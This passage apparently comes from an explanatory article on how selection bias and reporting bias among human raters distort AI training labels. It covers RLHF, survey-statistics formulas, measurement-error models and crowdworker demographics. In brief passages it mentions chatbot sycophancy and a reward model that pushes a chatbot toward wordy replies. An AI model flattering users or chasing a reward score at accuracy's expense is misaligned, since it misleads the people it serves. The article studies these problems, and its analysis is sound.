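# Selection bias and reporting bias from human raters in AI training data

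## Human raters, selection bias and reporting bias

Developers train many AI models on judgements from human raters, and each recorded judgement is called a label. Raters sort pictures into categories, describe photographs, write sample answers, mark posts as abusive and say which of two chatbot replies they like better. A rater may be a paid contractor, a medical specialist or a user who clicks a thumbs-up.

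Selection bias and reporting bias can both make labels differ from what they should record. Selection bias arises when the raters or items in a dataset differ systematically from the people the model will serve or the inputs it will handle. Reporting bias arises when what people record differs systematically from reality or from what they believe. The two often occur together but need different remedies. A more representative sample helps with selection bias, but it doesn't correct reporting bias when everyone in the sample answers a question falsely.

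### What raters do

The most familiar rating task is classification, such as reading a tweet and marking whether it contains offensive language. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) use a set of 3,000 tweets with fifteen such judgements each in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a short course that applies survey research methods to AI training data. They say large projects usually collect only about three judgements per item.

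In captioning, raters write free text instead of ticking boxes. For MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks through an online platform) wrote sentences describing the pictures. They had no checklist of objects, so they chose much of what to mention.

Writing example answers takes more skill. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (January 2022) announced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and reported that it followed users' intentions much better than the company's earlier GPT-3. To help train it, raters wrote the replies that the model should have given to requests such as explaining the moon landing to a six-year-old.

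Comparing two answers is quicker. *Humans Are Reading Copilot Prompts* (Joseph Cox, 2026), a report for the news site 404 Media based on internal documents, describes contractors who judge picture edits by Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. The rater sees two edited versions of a user's image side by side and picks the better one. Microsoft asks for a gut reaction in its written guidance: "When in doubt go with your first impression."

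Rating real conversations combines several of these jobs. In *Inside 'Project Lily'*, Cox (2026) reported that OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read what people type into ChatGPT. A rater on Project Lily picks a task from a dashboard and reads the user's prompt, which can be a whole conversation. Some prompts come with a summary of the user's past requests. The rater summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques a set of ChatGPT's replies. Under OpenAI's guide, replies should reflect the user's intent, give accurate help and sound "clear, natural and appropriately warm". The raters also train ChatGPT to avoid sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy.

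Several steps in that routine could skew the ratings, though none of them proves that the ratings are skewed. Raters choose their own tasks, and they score replies by guessing what a stranger wanted. Before raters see the conversations, OpenAI filters them to remove personal details, and the company says the filter sometimes removes too much or too little.

The practice extends beyond OpenAI. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) adds that Anthropic uses human review for users who turn the setting on, and that Google discloses human review of some saved Gemini chats. Meta told Fortune (2025) that it also works with contractors to improve the quality of its training data.

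### From labels to a trained model

To train a classifier, a developer gives the model an item, such as a tweet, and the model computes a probability for each possible category. Software compares these probabilities with the rater's label and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it would now assign the same tweet a slightly higher probability for the category the rater chose. After many thousands of these adjustments, the model can categorise tweets that no rater has seen.

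No one in this procedure supplies the truth about the tweet. The label is the only signal, so the model learns to predict what these raters would have ticked. The difference doesn't matter when raters tick accurately, but if they share a habit, the model learns it as if it were part of the task.

Training a chatbot takes more steps, because most requests have no single correct reply to check against. Developers begin with a language model that has already learned to continue text. They usually train it first on the example answers, by the same method of small corrections, until its replies are roughly the right kind. Then they have it generate two or more replies to the same request and ask raters which they prefer. The records of these choices are called preference data.

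Developers use the preference data to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a request and a reply and returns a single number. Training adjusts it until the reply the rater preferred tends to get the higher number. In the last stage, the chatbot writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and software adjusts the chatbot towards replies that score well. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

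Human raters take no part in that last stage. A limited number of their choices is used to estimate whether people would approve of a far larger number of replies, and training pushes the chatbot towards anything that raises the score. If hurried raters tend to prefer the longer of two replies, the reward model will learn to score longer replies higher, and the chatbot will give wordy answers to people who wanted one line.

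### Selection bias and reporting bias

Google's Machine Learning Crash Course, an online introduction for programmers, defines selection bias as choosing examples in a way that does not reflect their real-world distribution. It lists coverage, non-response and sampling bias as three forms.

Coverage bias is a gap in the pool the data come from. In an exercise from Google's *Types of Bias*, a phone app for German handwriting keeps mistaking ß for B because its developers trained it on American samples. Sampling bias occurs when the sample is not properly randomised. A surveyor who picks the first 200 customers to answer an email will probably get customers who are keener than average.

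Non-response bias arises when people who decline to take part differ from those who participate. In an example from Google, a company's engineers use a survey to predict staff turnover, and their prediction is more than 20 per cent too low. More than 80 per cent of the dissatisfied employees had opted out, compared with 15 per cent of the whole workforce. In a hypothetical company of 1,000 employees, 100 of them unhappy, similar opt-out rates could mean that 80 unhappy employees and 70 others don't reply. The 850 replies would then include 20 unhappy employees, or 2.4 per cent, compared with 10 per cent of the workforce.

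These examples concern people who supply data about themselves. A rating project can misrepresent two populations, the raters and the items, and Eckman and colleagues apply the survey vocabulary to both. Coverage fails if the recruitment platform misses certain kinds of rater. It also fails if certain items can never reach a rater. For example, if a company reviews only the chats of users who opt in, everyone else's requests go unrated. A rater who skips a confusing item produces non-response on a small scale.

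Missing data bias a dataset when the inclusion probability, meaning the chance that an item or a rater's judgement of it ends up in the dataset, rises or falls with what the developer wants to measure. A browser crash that deletes every fiftieth label, for example, makes the dataset smaller but does not bias it, because the loss is unrelated to what the labels say.

Google's course defines reporting bias as a mismatch between how often events, properties or outcomes appear in a dataset and how often they occur in the world. According to the course, this happens because people write down what is unusual or memorable and assume that the ordinary needs no record. Captions have the same bias, since few people mention the obvious. The course's example is a model trained to classify book reviews as positive or negative. Most of the reviews come from readers who loved or hated the book, because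 readers with a mild opinion seldom post one, so the model does worse on reviews in subtler language.

The example fits the course's own definition of non-response bias equally well, because the lukewarm readers did not take part. Whether to call this selection bias, because people are missing, or reporting bias, because opinions went unrecorded, is largely a matter of taste, and much real data is ambiguous in the same way.

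The food-diary example shows the difference between selection bias and reporting bias. Engineers want to predict diabetes from what people eat, so they collect diaries from 10,000 randomly chosen people around the world, of various ages, ethnic backgrounds and genders. The model performs very badly because the diarists were reluctant to admit how much unhealthy food they ate and recorded vegetables more reliably than crisps. Google says there is no selection bias in this example, since the sample was representative, but the data were still misleading. Another 10,000 diaries from people chosen the same way would have had the same omissions.

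A rough way to tell selection bias from reporting bias is to imagine that the developer had drawn a perfect random sample of raters and items, and that everyone had taken part. Any skew that would remain is reporting bias.

### The rater, the task designer and the author

A skewed label can reflect the choices of three people, which are easy to confuse: the person who wrote the source text, the person who designed the question, and the rater who answered it. In the Copilot project, a user asks for a sexualised edit of a woman's photograph, Microsoft decides what to ask about the result, and a contractor answers. Several contractors found the requests repellent, and one wrote "I recoiled" about pro-anorexia material. But Cox reports that Microsoft was paying them to judge the quality of the output, not to flag offensive content. The labels therefore record which edits succeeded but not the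 contractors' revulsion. Anyone who later read them as a record of what the raters approved of would be wrong because of how the question was designed.

In *Bias in, Bias out*, Cui, Huang and Adel (2025) similarly distinguish "instruction bias", which comes from the wording, guidelines or interface, from "annotator bias", which comes from the raters' own beliefs, habits and backgrounds. If a designer offers only the labels "positive", "negative" and "neutral", raters cannot record irony or mixed feelings. They will choose a label anyway, and the dataset will not show that the choice was difficult.

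Selection bias and reporting bias are hard to separate in practice. Cui and colleagues point to raters who mark friendly phrases in African-American Vernacular English as hateful because they do not know the dialect. The rater misreads the phrase, but the designer wrote guidelines that gave no help with dialect, and someone chose which raters to hire. The people who wrote the tweets did nothing wrong, but a moderation system trained on these labels will later remove their posts.

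Rater bias, strictly defined, comes from the rater's own choices and from the designer's choices that influence them. A writer's prejudice is a separate problem, because a rater who correctly labels a racist post as racist adds no bias. The two are hard to separate only when the same person is both writer and rater, as when a book reviewer writes the text and also gives the star rating used as its label.

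### Random error, shared error and honest disagreement

Raters also make plain mistakes, and developers' standard defence is to ask several people and take the majority answer. How well this works depends on the kind of error.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, break labelling error into parts. Some error is momentary, as when a tired rater marks "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" as true on one occasion and false on the next. Some comes from the rater, as when a person without medical knowledge consistently marks as false the correct claim that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of fractures. Some comes from the item, as with the ambiguous sentence "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", which will trouble even careful readers.

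Raters' momentary slips largely cancel out in a majority vote. If each rater errs one time in five, independently of the others, the majority is wrong about 10 per cent of the time with three raters, 6 per cent with five, and 1 per cent with eleven. But if 70 per cent of the available raters misread a piece of slang in the same way, the majority is wrong 78 per cent of the time with three raters and 92 per cent with eleven. In that case, adding raters makes the result less accurate while making it look more certain.

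Some raters are consistently strict and others consistently lenient, and their errors offset each other if the project hires both. If it recruits mostly one kind, the errors point in the same direction, and this is how selection bias among raters gets into the labels. According to Eckman and colleagues, who labels the data matters when raters' characteristics correlate with the labels they give.

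All of this assumes that there is a right answer, but many of the tasks that now matter most may not have one. Eckman and colleagues distinguish labelling, which tends to be objective (is there a dog in the picture?), from human feedback, which tends to be subjective (which reply is better?). Chew and colleagues let the true answer differ between raters. In their example, one rater finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive on two readings and another finds it inoffensive on both. Both stand by their answers when they look back, and neither has made an error, because they have different thresholds for what is offensive.

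*VariErr NLI* (2024), a dataset by Weber-Genzel and colleagues, applies that idea of standing by one's answer. Four raters judged whether the second sentence in each of 500 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and gave a one-sentence reason for each label. They produced 1,933 labels with reasons. Two months later, the same four judged whether the pooled labels and reasons made sense, without knowing whose they were.

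Chew and colleagues analysed the results under two definitions of error. When they counted every departure from the consensus as a mistake, items varied more than raters did (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the statistical model's scale), and ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of a mistake that clear items had. The method itself produces some of that difference, because the researchers inferred ambiguity from the labelling patterns. When they counted only the labels that raters later rejected as their own mistakes, items hardly varied (0.05), raters varied a great deal (1.19), and ambiguous items drew fewer retractions than clear ones. Raters therefore still stood by many of the labels that counted as errors under the first definition.

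Four raters on one task provide little evidence, and the researchers caution that two people may agree consistently because they share a shortcut or the same training. Standing by an answer also doesn't make it legitimate, since the rater who is wrong about vitamin D would presumably stand by that answer too. Disagreement counts as a real difference of view when the rater has understood the item, would give the same answer on reflection, and is answering a question that facts can't settle.

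When labels record personal judgements, reporting bias still has a clear meaning, because raters can misreport a judgement as easily as a fact. Selection bias arguably gets more serious, because the aim is now to measure the spread of views in some population, and the developer has to decide which population. Eckman and colleagues give the example of anti-gay tweets that a straight majority of raters may mark as safe. If a developer keeps only the majority label, the gay raters' judgements disappear from the training data, even if the project made an effort to recruit those raters.

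## How missing and misreported labels distort what a model learns

Survey statisticians worked out long ago how to calculate the error in an average when some people don't answer. The same calculation applies when raters leave some posts unlabelled, and a short extension gives the effect on a trained classifier.

### The bias in a labelled sample

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a pool of posts is offensive. Each post has a value Y, which is 1 if the post is offensive and 0 if it is harmless. It also has an inclusion probability π, the chance that it ends up with a label. The developer averages Y over the labelled posts. Bethlehem (2020), in *Working with Response Probabilities*, gives the approximate gap between that average and the true average for the whole pool:

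bias ≈ Cov(π, Y) / π̄

Cov(π, Y), the covariance of π and Y, is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It is negative when offensive posts are less likely than harmless ones to get a label, and zero when both are equally likely to get one. The denominator, π̄, is the mean inclusion probability, so a given covariance causes more distortion when raters label little of the pool.

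In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 posts, 300 are offensive. Raters dislike reading the offensive posts, so they label each with probability 0.5, but they label each harmless post with probability 0.9. On average, they label 150 offensive posts and 630 harmless ones. The labelled set therefore has 780 posts, and 19.2 per cent of them are offensive, compared with 30 per cent of the full pool.

The formula gives the same answer. The mean inclusion probability is 0.78. The average of π times Y is 0.15, and the product of the averages is 0.78 × 0.30, or 0.234, so the covariance is −0.084. Dividing the covariance by 0.78 gives a bias of −0.108, so the estimate is about 11 percentage points too low.

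A larger pool of posts doesn't remove the bias. From a million posts, the same raters would label 150,000 offensive and 630,000 harmless ones, and the share would still be 19.2 per cent. Only the margin of error would change, falling from about 2.8 percentage points either side to less than 0.1, so the developer would be more confident in the same wrong number. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026), a study of polling for the 2024 US presidential election, shows mathematically that the error, measured in standard errors, grows with the square root of the sample size if the fraction sampled and the correlation between taking part and the answer both stay fixed. For the posts, it grows from about 8 standard errors to about 240.

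Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, found this effect in estimates of the share of American adults who had received a first dose of a Covid-19 vaccine. The Delphi-Facebook survey had about 250,000 responses a week, yet by May 2021 its estimate was 17 percentage points above the official count. An Axios-Ipsos panel with about 1,000 responses per round was 4.2 points off. In April, the larger survey was no more accurate than a simple random sample of 10 people. By a similar calculation, the 780 labelled posts and the 780,000 are each only as informative as a random sample of about 18.

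Labelling a larger share of the pool can make the estimate worse. If a bonus persuades raters to label every harmless post but they still skip half the offensive ones, the developer gets 850 labels instead of 780, and the offensive share falls to 17.6 per cent. In surveys, too, response rate and bias are only loosely related. In *Science and survey management*, Tourangeau describes a reanalysis of 955 estimates of non-response bias that found a correlation of only −0.19 between response rate and relative bias. The correlation was stronger, between −0.40 and −0.55, when the comparison used each survey's average bias and gave more weight to surveys with many estimates. Tourangeau also stresses that non-response bias belongs to a particular estimate, not to a survey as a whole. For example, the 780 labelled posts would give a good estimate of the share written before noon if the time of writing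 didn't affect whether raters labelled them.

### What a classifier learns from the gaps

*Position*, a paper on survey methods for training data, distinguishes labelling projects, which look for patterns that predict the labels of new items, from surveys, which estimate proportions in a population (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024). Developers seldom want the proportions themselves. A classifier, for example, estimates the probability that a post is offensive given its features, which are the information about the post that the model receives as input, such as its wording and length.

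If 1,000 posts have identical features and 600 of them are offensive, raters who label at the same rates as before will label 300 of the offensive posts and 360 of the harmless ones. The model then learns from 660 posts, 300 of them offensive, and estimates the probability that such a post is offensive at about 0.45, when the true figure is 0.60. A moderation system that removes posts scoring above 0.5 would leave these up.

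The general rule is simplest in odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. Let p be the true probability that a post with given features is offensive. Among labelled posts with those features, offensive ones appear in proportion to p times their inclusion probability, and harmless ones in proportion to (1 − p) times theirs. Dividing one by the other gives:

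observed odds = true odds × (inclusion probability if offensive ÷ inclusion probability if harmless)

In the example, the true odds are 0.60/0.40, or 1.5. Multiplying them by 0.5/0.9 gives odds of 0.83, or a probability of about 0.45. Fithian and Hastie (2013), in *Local case-control sampling*, derive the same rule for log-odds, where the multiplication becomes the addition of a constant.

The distortion is largest in the middle of the scale. A true probability of 0.90 becomes 0.83, 0.50 becomes 0.36, and 0.10 becomes 0.06. At a threshold of 0.5, the system misjudges every post whose true probability lies between 0.50 and 0.64. The posts stay in the same order, so the error doesn't affect a developer who only wants the worst posts at the top of a queue. A developer who knew the two inclusion probabilities could undo the error by lowering the threshold to 0.36. The textbook *Linear Model and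 Extensions* (2024) states the equivalent result for logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Only the model's baseline (its intercept) shifts, and the estimated effects of the features remain sound.

That reassurance depends on two conditions. The first is that the ratio of inclusion probabilities is the same for every kind of post. Fithian and Hastie note that the rule still holds if the ratio varies with the features, but each kind of post then gets its own shift. If raters skip most of the offensive posts in one dialect and hardly any in another, the model will underrate offence in the first dialect, and even its ranking of posts across the two dialects will be wrong.

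The second condition is that the model can represent the true pattern. Fithian and Hastie invent a rare disease for which a tenth of the population has a family history. Eating oatmeal raises the risk for those people and lowers it for everyone else, but the fitted model includes only one oatmeal effect for the whole population. When fitted to the whole population, the model estimates that oatmeal multiplies the odds of disease by about 4. That estimate falls to 0.44 in a sample with equal numbers of sick and healthy people, which makes oatmeal look protective instead of harmful. Disease is so rare among people without a family history that they hardly influence the first fit, but the extra sick people in the second sample give that group much more influence. A model with a separate oatmeal effect for each group would avoid the reversal.

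### Selection on features the model can see

Statisticians distinguish three kinds of missing data. Data are missing completely at random if their absence is unrelated to anything, as when a browser crash deletes labels. They are missing at random (a rather misleading name) if their absence depends only on things the developer has observed. They are missing not at random if their absence depends on the missing value itself, even after accounting for everything observed.

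Missing labels do less harm to a classifier when raters skip posts because of features such as length, regardless of what the label would have been. Suppose raters skip 40 per cent of long posts because they are tedious, whether or not they are offensive. The model sees fewer long posts, but the proportion of offensive ones among them is right. Offensive and inoffensive posts with the same features are equally likely to be included, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 1 and the odds that such a post is offensive don't change.

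Volunteering is a clear case of data missing not at random. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013) describes research showing that people who volunteer are more likely to answer surveys, so surveys overstate how many people volunteer. The difference persists within demographic groups, so giving extra weight to groups with few respondents can't remove this bias. Sverchkov writes in *Testing Bias of Mean Estimates Due to Not Missing at Random Nonresponse* that most survey adjustments assume data are missing at random, although in many practical situations the chance of responding depends on the answer.

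Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, simulated all three kinds. They generated 10,000 cases, gave a model the exact formula behind the outcomes, and hid some of the labels in five ways. They then compared the model's performance on the cases that still had labels with its performance on all the cases. The table gives three of their scores. Precision is the share of the model's positive predictions that are correct. AUROC is the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Calibration is whether events given a probability of 70 per cent happen 70 per cent of the time.

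| Which labels remain | Accuracy | AUROC | Precision | Apparent calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.75 | Correct |
| A random half | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.75 | Correct |
| Mostly hard cases | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.63 | Correct |
| Mostly easy cases | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.85 | Correct |
| All negatives, half the positives | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.61 | Predictions look too high |
| All positives, half the negatives | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.86 | Predictions look too low |

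Selection on features left calibration intact, as the theory predicts, but made the same model look much better or worse than it was. Selection on the label instead left AUROC unchanged but made the model poorly calibrated. Accuracy also stayed the same under label selection, but only because this model happened to be equally good at identifying positives and negatives.

Selection on observed features can still make test scores misleading. Corbin and colleagues trained three models on hospital records to flag blood tests with predictable results, then simulated what would happen if doctors stopped ordering those tests. Only the harder cases then produced results, so the models' apparent AUROC dropped by up to 20 per cent although the models hadn't changed. A hospital might have scrapped a working tool because of this drop. Selection on observed features can also bias estimates of how common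 a label is. If long posts are offensive more often than short ones, skipping long posts lowers the measured share of offensive posts, and the covariance formula applies in full.

A worse problem arises when some kinds of item almost never get a label. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) gives the example of bail. In New Hampshire, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release, so no one observes how they would have behaved on bail. A model trained on released defendants can only extrapolate to those who are never released. The researchers tested this problem on records from a child-maltreatment hotline, using partly artificial outcomes. The model did badly on cases that call workers would confidently have dismissed, but this was visible only after the researchers added such cases to the test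 set. With the real outcomes they found little difference, probably because call workers had dismissed few cases with that much confidence.

Selection can also depend on information available to the rater but not to the model. A rater might skip a post because of an attached photograph, while the model receives only the text. Among posts with identical text, the offensive ones then go unlabelled more often, which again shifts the odds that a labelled post is offensive. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes the general case, in which a model's error rate on labelled items may differ from its true error rate however much data the developer collects.

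### Labels that are present but wrong

So far every recorded label has been correct. Now suppose that raters mark a tenth of the 150 labelled offensive posts as harmless, perhaps because marking a post as offensive would have brought up a form to fill in. The dataset then holds 135 offensive labels and 645 harmless ones, and the offensive share falls from 19.2 to 17.3 per cent.

If the developer knows the inclusion probabilities, inverse weighting corrects for missing labels. Each label counts as one divided by its inclusion probability. A labelled offensive post that had a 0.5 chance of getting a label counts as two posts, itself and one that raters skipped, while a harmless post with a 0.9 chance counts as 1.11. Without misreporting, the 150 offensive labels count as 300 and the 630 harmless ones as 700, which restores the true 30 per cent and the classifier's probability of 0.60. In simulations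 by Corbin and colleagues, such weights recovered the true scores in every scenario, but the researchers knew the probabilities exactly because they had set them.

Weighting doesn't correct misreported labels, because it makes up for missing labels by giving the recorded ones more weight, including the false ones. The 135 offensive labels count as 270. The 15 misreported posts also count double, but as harmless, so the weighted share of offensive posts is 27 per cent. In practice the developer couldn't identify those 15 and would give them the lower weight for harmless posts, which makes the figure 27.4 per cent.

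Skipping and misreporting also affect a classifier differently. Skipping multiplies the odds that a post is offensive, so a post that is certainly offensive keeps a probability of 1. Misreporting one offensive post in ten multiplies the probability itself by 0.9 after the weights have corrected for skipping, so no post can score above 0.90. To undo this, the developer also needs to know the misreporting rate. Dividing 27 per cent by 0.9 gives 30 per cent again.

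Statisticians have argued about this distinction in the vaccine surveys. In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) defended the Delphi-Facebook survey on behalf of the Carnegie Mellon University group that ran it. They argued that the survey did well at its intended goals, and that Bradley and colleagues' framework does not account for measurement error, meaning recorded answers that differ from the truth. The 17-point gap remains, but their objection makes it unclear how much of it came from who answered and how much from what they said.

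### Error from the item, the rater and the situation

A flat misreporting rate of one in ten is a simplification. Chew and colleagues combine their three sources of error, the item, the rater and the moment, in a measurement model. In its basic form, the label that rater i gives item j on occasion t is

recorded label = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

Here μⱼ is the item's true label, βⱼ the error due to the item's difficulty, ρᵢ the rater's stable tendency to err, and σᵢⱼₜ a momentary slip caused by the situation, such as tiredness. Categories like "offensive" can't be added, so the researchers treat the sum as a hidden propensity to give the correct label and convert it to a probability. The influences add on this hidden scale, so they multiply the odds of a mistake.

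The standard deviations reported earlier for the sentence pairs in VariErr NLI can be restated as error rates. When labels are judged against the consensus, a typical rater errs on a typical item about 18 per cent of the time. An item one standard deviation harder than average raises this to 32 per cent, while a rater one standard deviation more error-prone raises it only to 23 per cent. When labels are judged against the raters' own later judgement, the typical error rate is about 7 per cent. A harder item barely changes this rate, but a more error-prone rater raises it to 21 per cent.

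The test is weakest at measuring the effect of the rater's situation. The standard deviation for situation was 0.22, but no rater labelled the same item twice. The two "trials" in the consensus analysis are the same answer scored twice, with and without checking whether the rater's explanation made sense. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how much tiredness or distraction affects labels.

For tasks with no single true answer, Chew and colleagues replace μⱼ with μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, where δᵢⱼ is the stable difference between what rater i believes about item j and what the population believes. This separates having a different view from failing to express one's view. For example, if a rater thinks sarcasm is offensive but regularly fails to notice it, their labels are wrong by their own standard.

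To find out which kind of task VariErr NLI is, the researchers analysed 7,710 judgements of whether a label and its explanation made sense. The typical chance of approval was about 90 per cent. Approval varied most with the judge (standard deviation 1.08) and the item (0.97), less with the pairing of label writer and judge (0.48), and hardly at all with the label writer (0.13). The researchers conclude that the task fits individual truths better than a single shared one, but the evidence looks more mixed. They had said that in a clear case of individual truths, variation between label writers and between pairings would far exceed variation between items, and here both were smaller.

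The covariance formula for posts also applies to raters, with ρᵢ or δᵢⱼ in place of Y. It then approximates the skew that results when lenient raters are more likely than strict ones to take part.

### What no one can learn from the labels alone

A developer might have 1,000 posts, of which raters labelled 150 offensive and 630 harmless and left 220 unlabelled. Even if every label is correct, the true share of offensive posts could be anywhere from 15 per cent, if all the unlabelled posts are harmless, to 37 per cent, if all are offensive. It would be 30 per cent if raters labelled half the offensive posts and nine-tenths of the harmless ones, and 19.2 per cent if they labelled 78 per cent of each. All these shares fit the data equally well, so no test on the 780 labels can determine which is correct.

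The same goes for the classifier. *Regression for partially observed variables and nonparametric quantiles of conditional probabilities* (2007) shows that when inclusion depends on the outcome, the data determine only the distorted probability. The true probability and the two inclusion probabilities can't all be recovered from it. The developer also can't simply estimate the covariance and subtract the bias, because the missing answers make the covariance hard to estimate, as Flygare and Hedlin note in *Empirical Study on the Size of Nonresponse Bias*.

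Ordinary testing won't reveal the problem either, because developers usually check the finished model on labelled items they have set aside, and those items went through the same selection. Among test posts that the model scores at 0.45, about 45 per cent will be offensive, so the model looks well calibrated, even though 60 per cent of such posts in the whole pool are offensive. Corbin and colleagues give the same warning about models fitted to selected data.

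Misreporting adds to the ambiguity because different rater behaviour can produce the same label counts. Suppose there are 300 offensive posts and 700 harmless ones. Raters who skip half the offensive posts and a tenth of the harmless ones, and who misreport a tenth of the offensive posts they do label, produce 135 offensive labels and 645 harmless ones. Honest raters who label 45 per cent of the offensive posts and about 92 per cent of the harmless ones produce the same counts. Comparing raters won't distinguish the two cases if they all misreport in the same way.

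To get further, the developer has to add an assumption or new information. An assumption about why labels are missing can make the gaps themselves informative. For instance, if raters tend to skip ambiguous posts, the missing labels cluster around the boundary between offensive and harmless posts, which helps locate it. *Learning from Uncertainty-dependent Missing Labels for Semi-supervised Classification* (2026) develops the theory for this case, in which the chance of a missing label depends on how uncertain the classification is. According to *Informative missingness and its implications in semi-supervised learning* (2025), the gain is largest when the classes overlap moderately, few items have labels, and the chance of a missing label depends strongly on uncertainty or class. However, the developer can't use the labels to confirm that the assumption is right.

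A small amount of new information can be enough if the developer controls how it is chosen. In the example, 150 of the 220 unlabelled posts are offensive. If the developer picks 50 of these at random and ensures that raters label them all accurately, about 34 should be offensive. Scaling that up to all 220 and adding the 150 already found gives an estimate that 30 per cent of all posts are offensive, with a margin of error of about 3 points.

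## Who becomes a rater and who stays

Eckman and colleagues trace selection bias among raters to traits that influence both whether someone takes the work and which label they give. In their example, a keen cyclist is annoyed by cars that park in bike lanes. The cyclist is more likely than other people to accept a job labelling possible violations, and to see a violation where others would not. The dataset could then overstate the number of violations even though every rater answered honestly.

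Such traits can matter at several steps between the general population and a finished dataset. People have to hear of the work, accept its pay and content, pass any test, and stay long enough to supply many labels. The evidence is much better for some of these steps than for others.

### Who hears of the work and accepts it

A platform's payment methods can limit which countries most of its workers come from. *Characterizing the Global Crowd Workforce* (Posch, Bleier and colleagues, 2018) reports that Americans and Indians made up more than 80 per cent of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a long-established crowdwork platform. This is probably because MTurk paid people in other countries only in Amazon gift cards.

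Prolific, a platform that many academic researchers use, has a different mix. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) puts Prolific's active pool at about 102,000 workers in the United States and 53,500 in the United Kingdom, so the UK has about half as many workers as the US despite having about a fifth of its population. In *SCOOTER* (2025), a project in which people judge images altered to fool AI models, most of the Prolific participants were under 40, and South Africans were noticeably overrepresented.

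Pay and content may also affect who stays. Koebler (2026) reports from Nairobi in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* that Kenyan data workers often earn just a few dollars a day. One of them, Michael Geoffrey Asia, spent eight hours a day labelling every frame of pornographic videos, then worked a second job writing sexual messages as the human behind supposed AI companions. He developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder, and eventually quit. If the people who find such material hardest to bear leave first, those who remain may have a higher threshold for calling something disturbing. One man's account can't show how much the labels of people who leave differ from those of people who stay.

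American raters don't necessarily earn much either. The Communications Workers of America and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers for the union's report *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. The median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or about $22,600 a year, and a quarter of respondents relied on public assistance. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30 per cent said they were paid for that time. The work therefore suits people who can be on call at home for an uncertain income. The sample is small and the union campaigns for these workers, so the percentages may not hold for the whole workforce.

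At the other end of the market, professionals earn $150 an hour or more. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes how brokers such as Mercor, Surge and Outlier recruit programmers, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists to train models for companies including OpenAI and Meta. Many are between jobs or short of work. The article mentions professionals who have been through layoffs, underemployed writers, and new graduates with advanced degrees in a bad job market. Others have full-time jobs and rate in their spare time. Lawyers hired this way have legal expertise, but presumably few of them have a full caseload.

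### How crowdworkers differ from other people

Posch and colleagues ran one of the largest surveys of crowdworkers. In 2016 and 2017 they collected 18,000 responses from ten countries on CrowdFlower, then one of the two dominant platforms for small paid tasks, and kept 11,946 after removing people who failed attention checks. Most workers in every country were between 18 and 34. Men were the majority everywhere except the United States and the Philippines, and usually made up more than 60 per cent. At least 30 per cent of workers in each country had a bachelor's degree or higher, with the highest proportions in India and the Philippines. In nine of the ten countries, more than 35 per cent also had a full-time job.

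The survey by Posch and colleagues compares crowdworkers across countries, but does not compare them with the general population. For that, they cite earlier studies of MTurk, which found that American workers were better educated and slightly younger than the US population, but had lower incomes. These figures are old, and the brokers who recruit credentialed professionals draw on a different group. *Data Enrichment Work and AI Labor in Latin America and the Caribbean*, a 2025 survey of 100 crowdworkers, also found them notably well educated, though the researchers warn that the sample does not represent the region.

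Raters' political views can be lopsided too. Of 200 American MTurk workers who completed an experiment in *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), a study of how crowds judge misinformation, 46 per cent considered themselves Democrats and 28 per cent Republicans.

Studies of crowdworkers usually measure age, education and party, but crowdworkers also spend their time differently from the general population. For *The Daily Lives of Crowdsourced U.S. Respondents*, Rinderknecht, Doan and Sayer (2025) collected time diaries from 136 MTurk and 156 Prolific workers and compared them with 468 from the American Time Use Survey, a national study. The crowdworkers spent less time on housework, travel and caring for other people, and more time at home and alone. MTurk workers also did more paid work than the national sample, while Prolific workers had more leisure.

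These differences remained after the researchers adjusted for demographics. A 35-year-old woman with a degree who rates posts online may therefore spend her day rather differently from others of her age, sex and education. Whether this affects her labels depends on the task. It probably doesn't affect whether she sees a dog in a photograph, but it could affect which of two answers she prefers when a user asks for advice about an exhausted toddler. The diaries are evidence of a possible source of bias, but someone would have to compare labels to measure it.

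### What screening selects for

Employers often test candidate raters before hiring them. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of research on reinforcement learning from human feedback, describes two standard criteria: agreement with other raters on the same example, and agreement with experts. Both can catch careless people, but on questions without a right answer they can also exclude careful people whose views are unusual.

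OpenAI's recruitment for InstructGPT is a well-documented historical case. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, explain that the company hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Candidates took a test with four parts:

- They flagged sensitive material, such as toxic, sexual or political text, and the researchers checked how often the flags matched their own.
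- They ranked several model answers to the same prompt, and the researchers again measured agreement with their own rankings.
- They wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7.
- They named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to identify sensitive speech.

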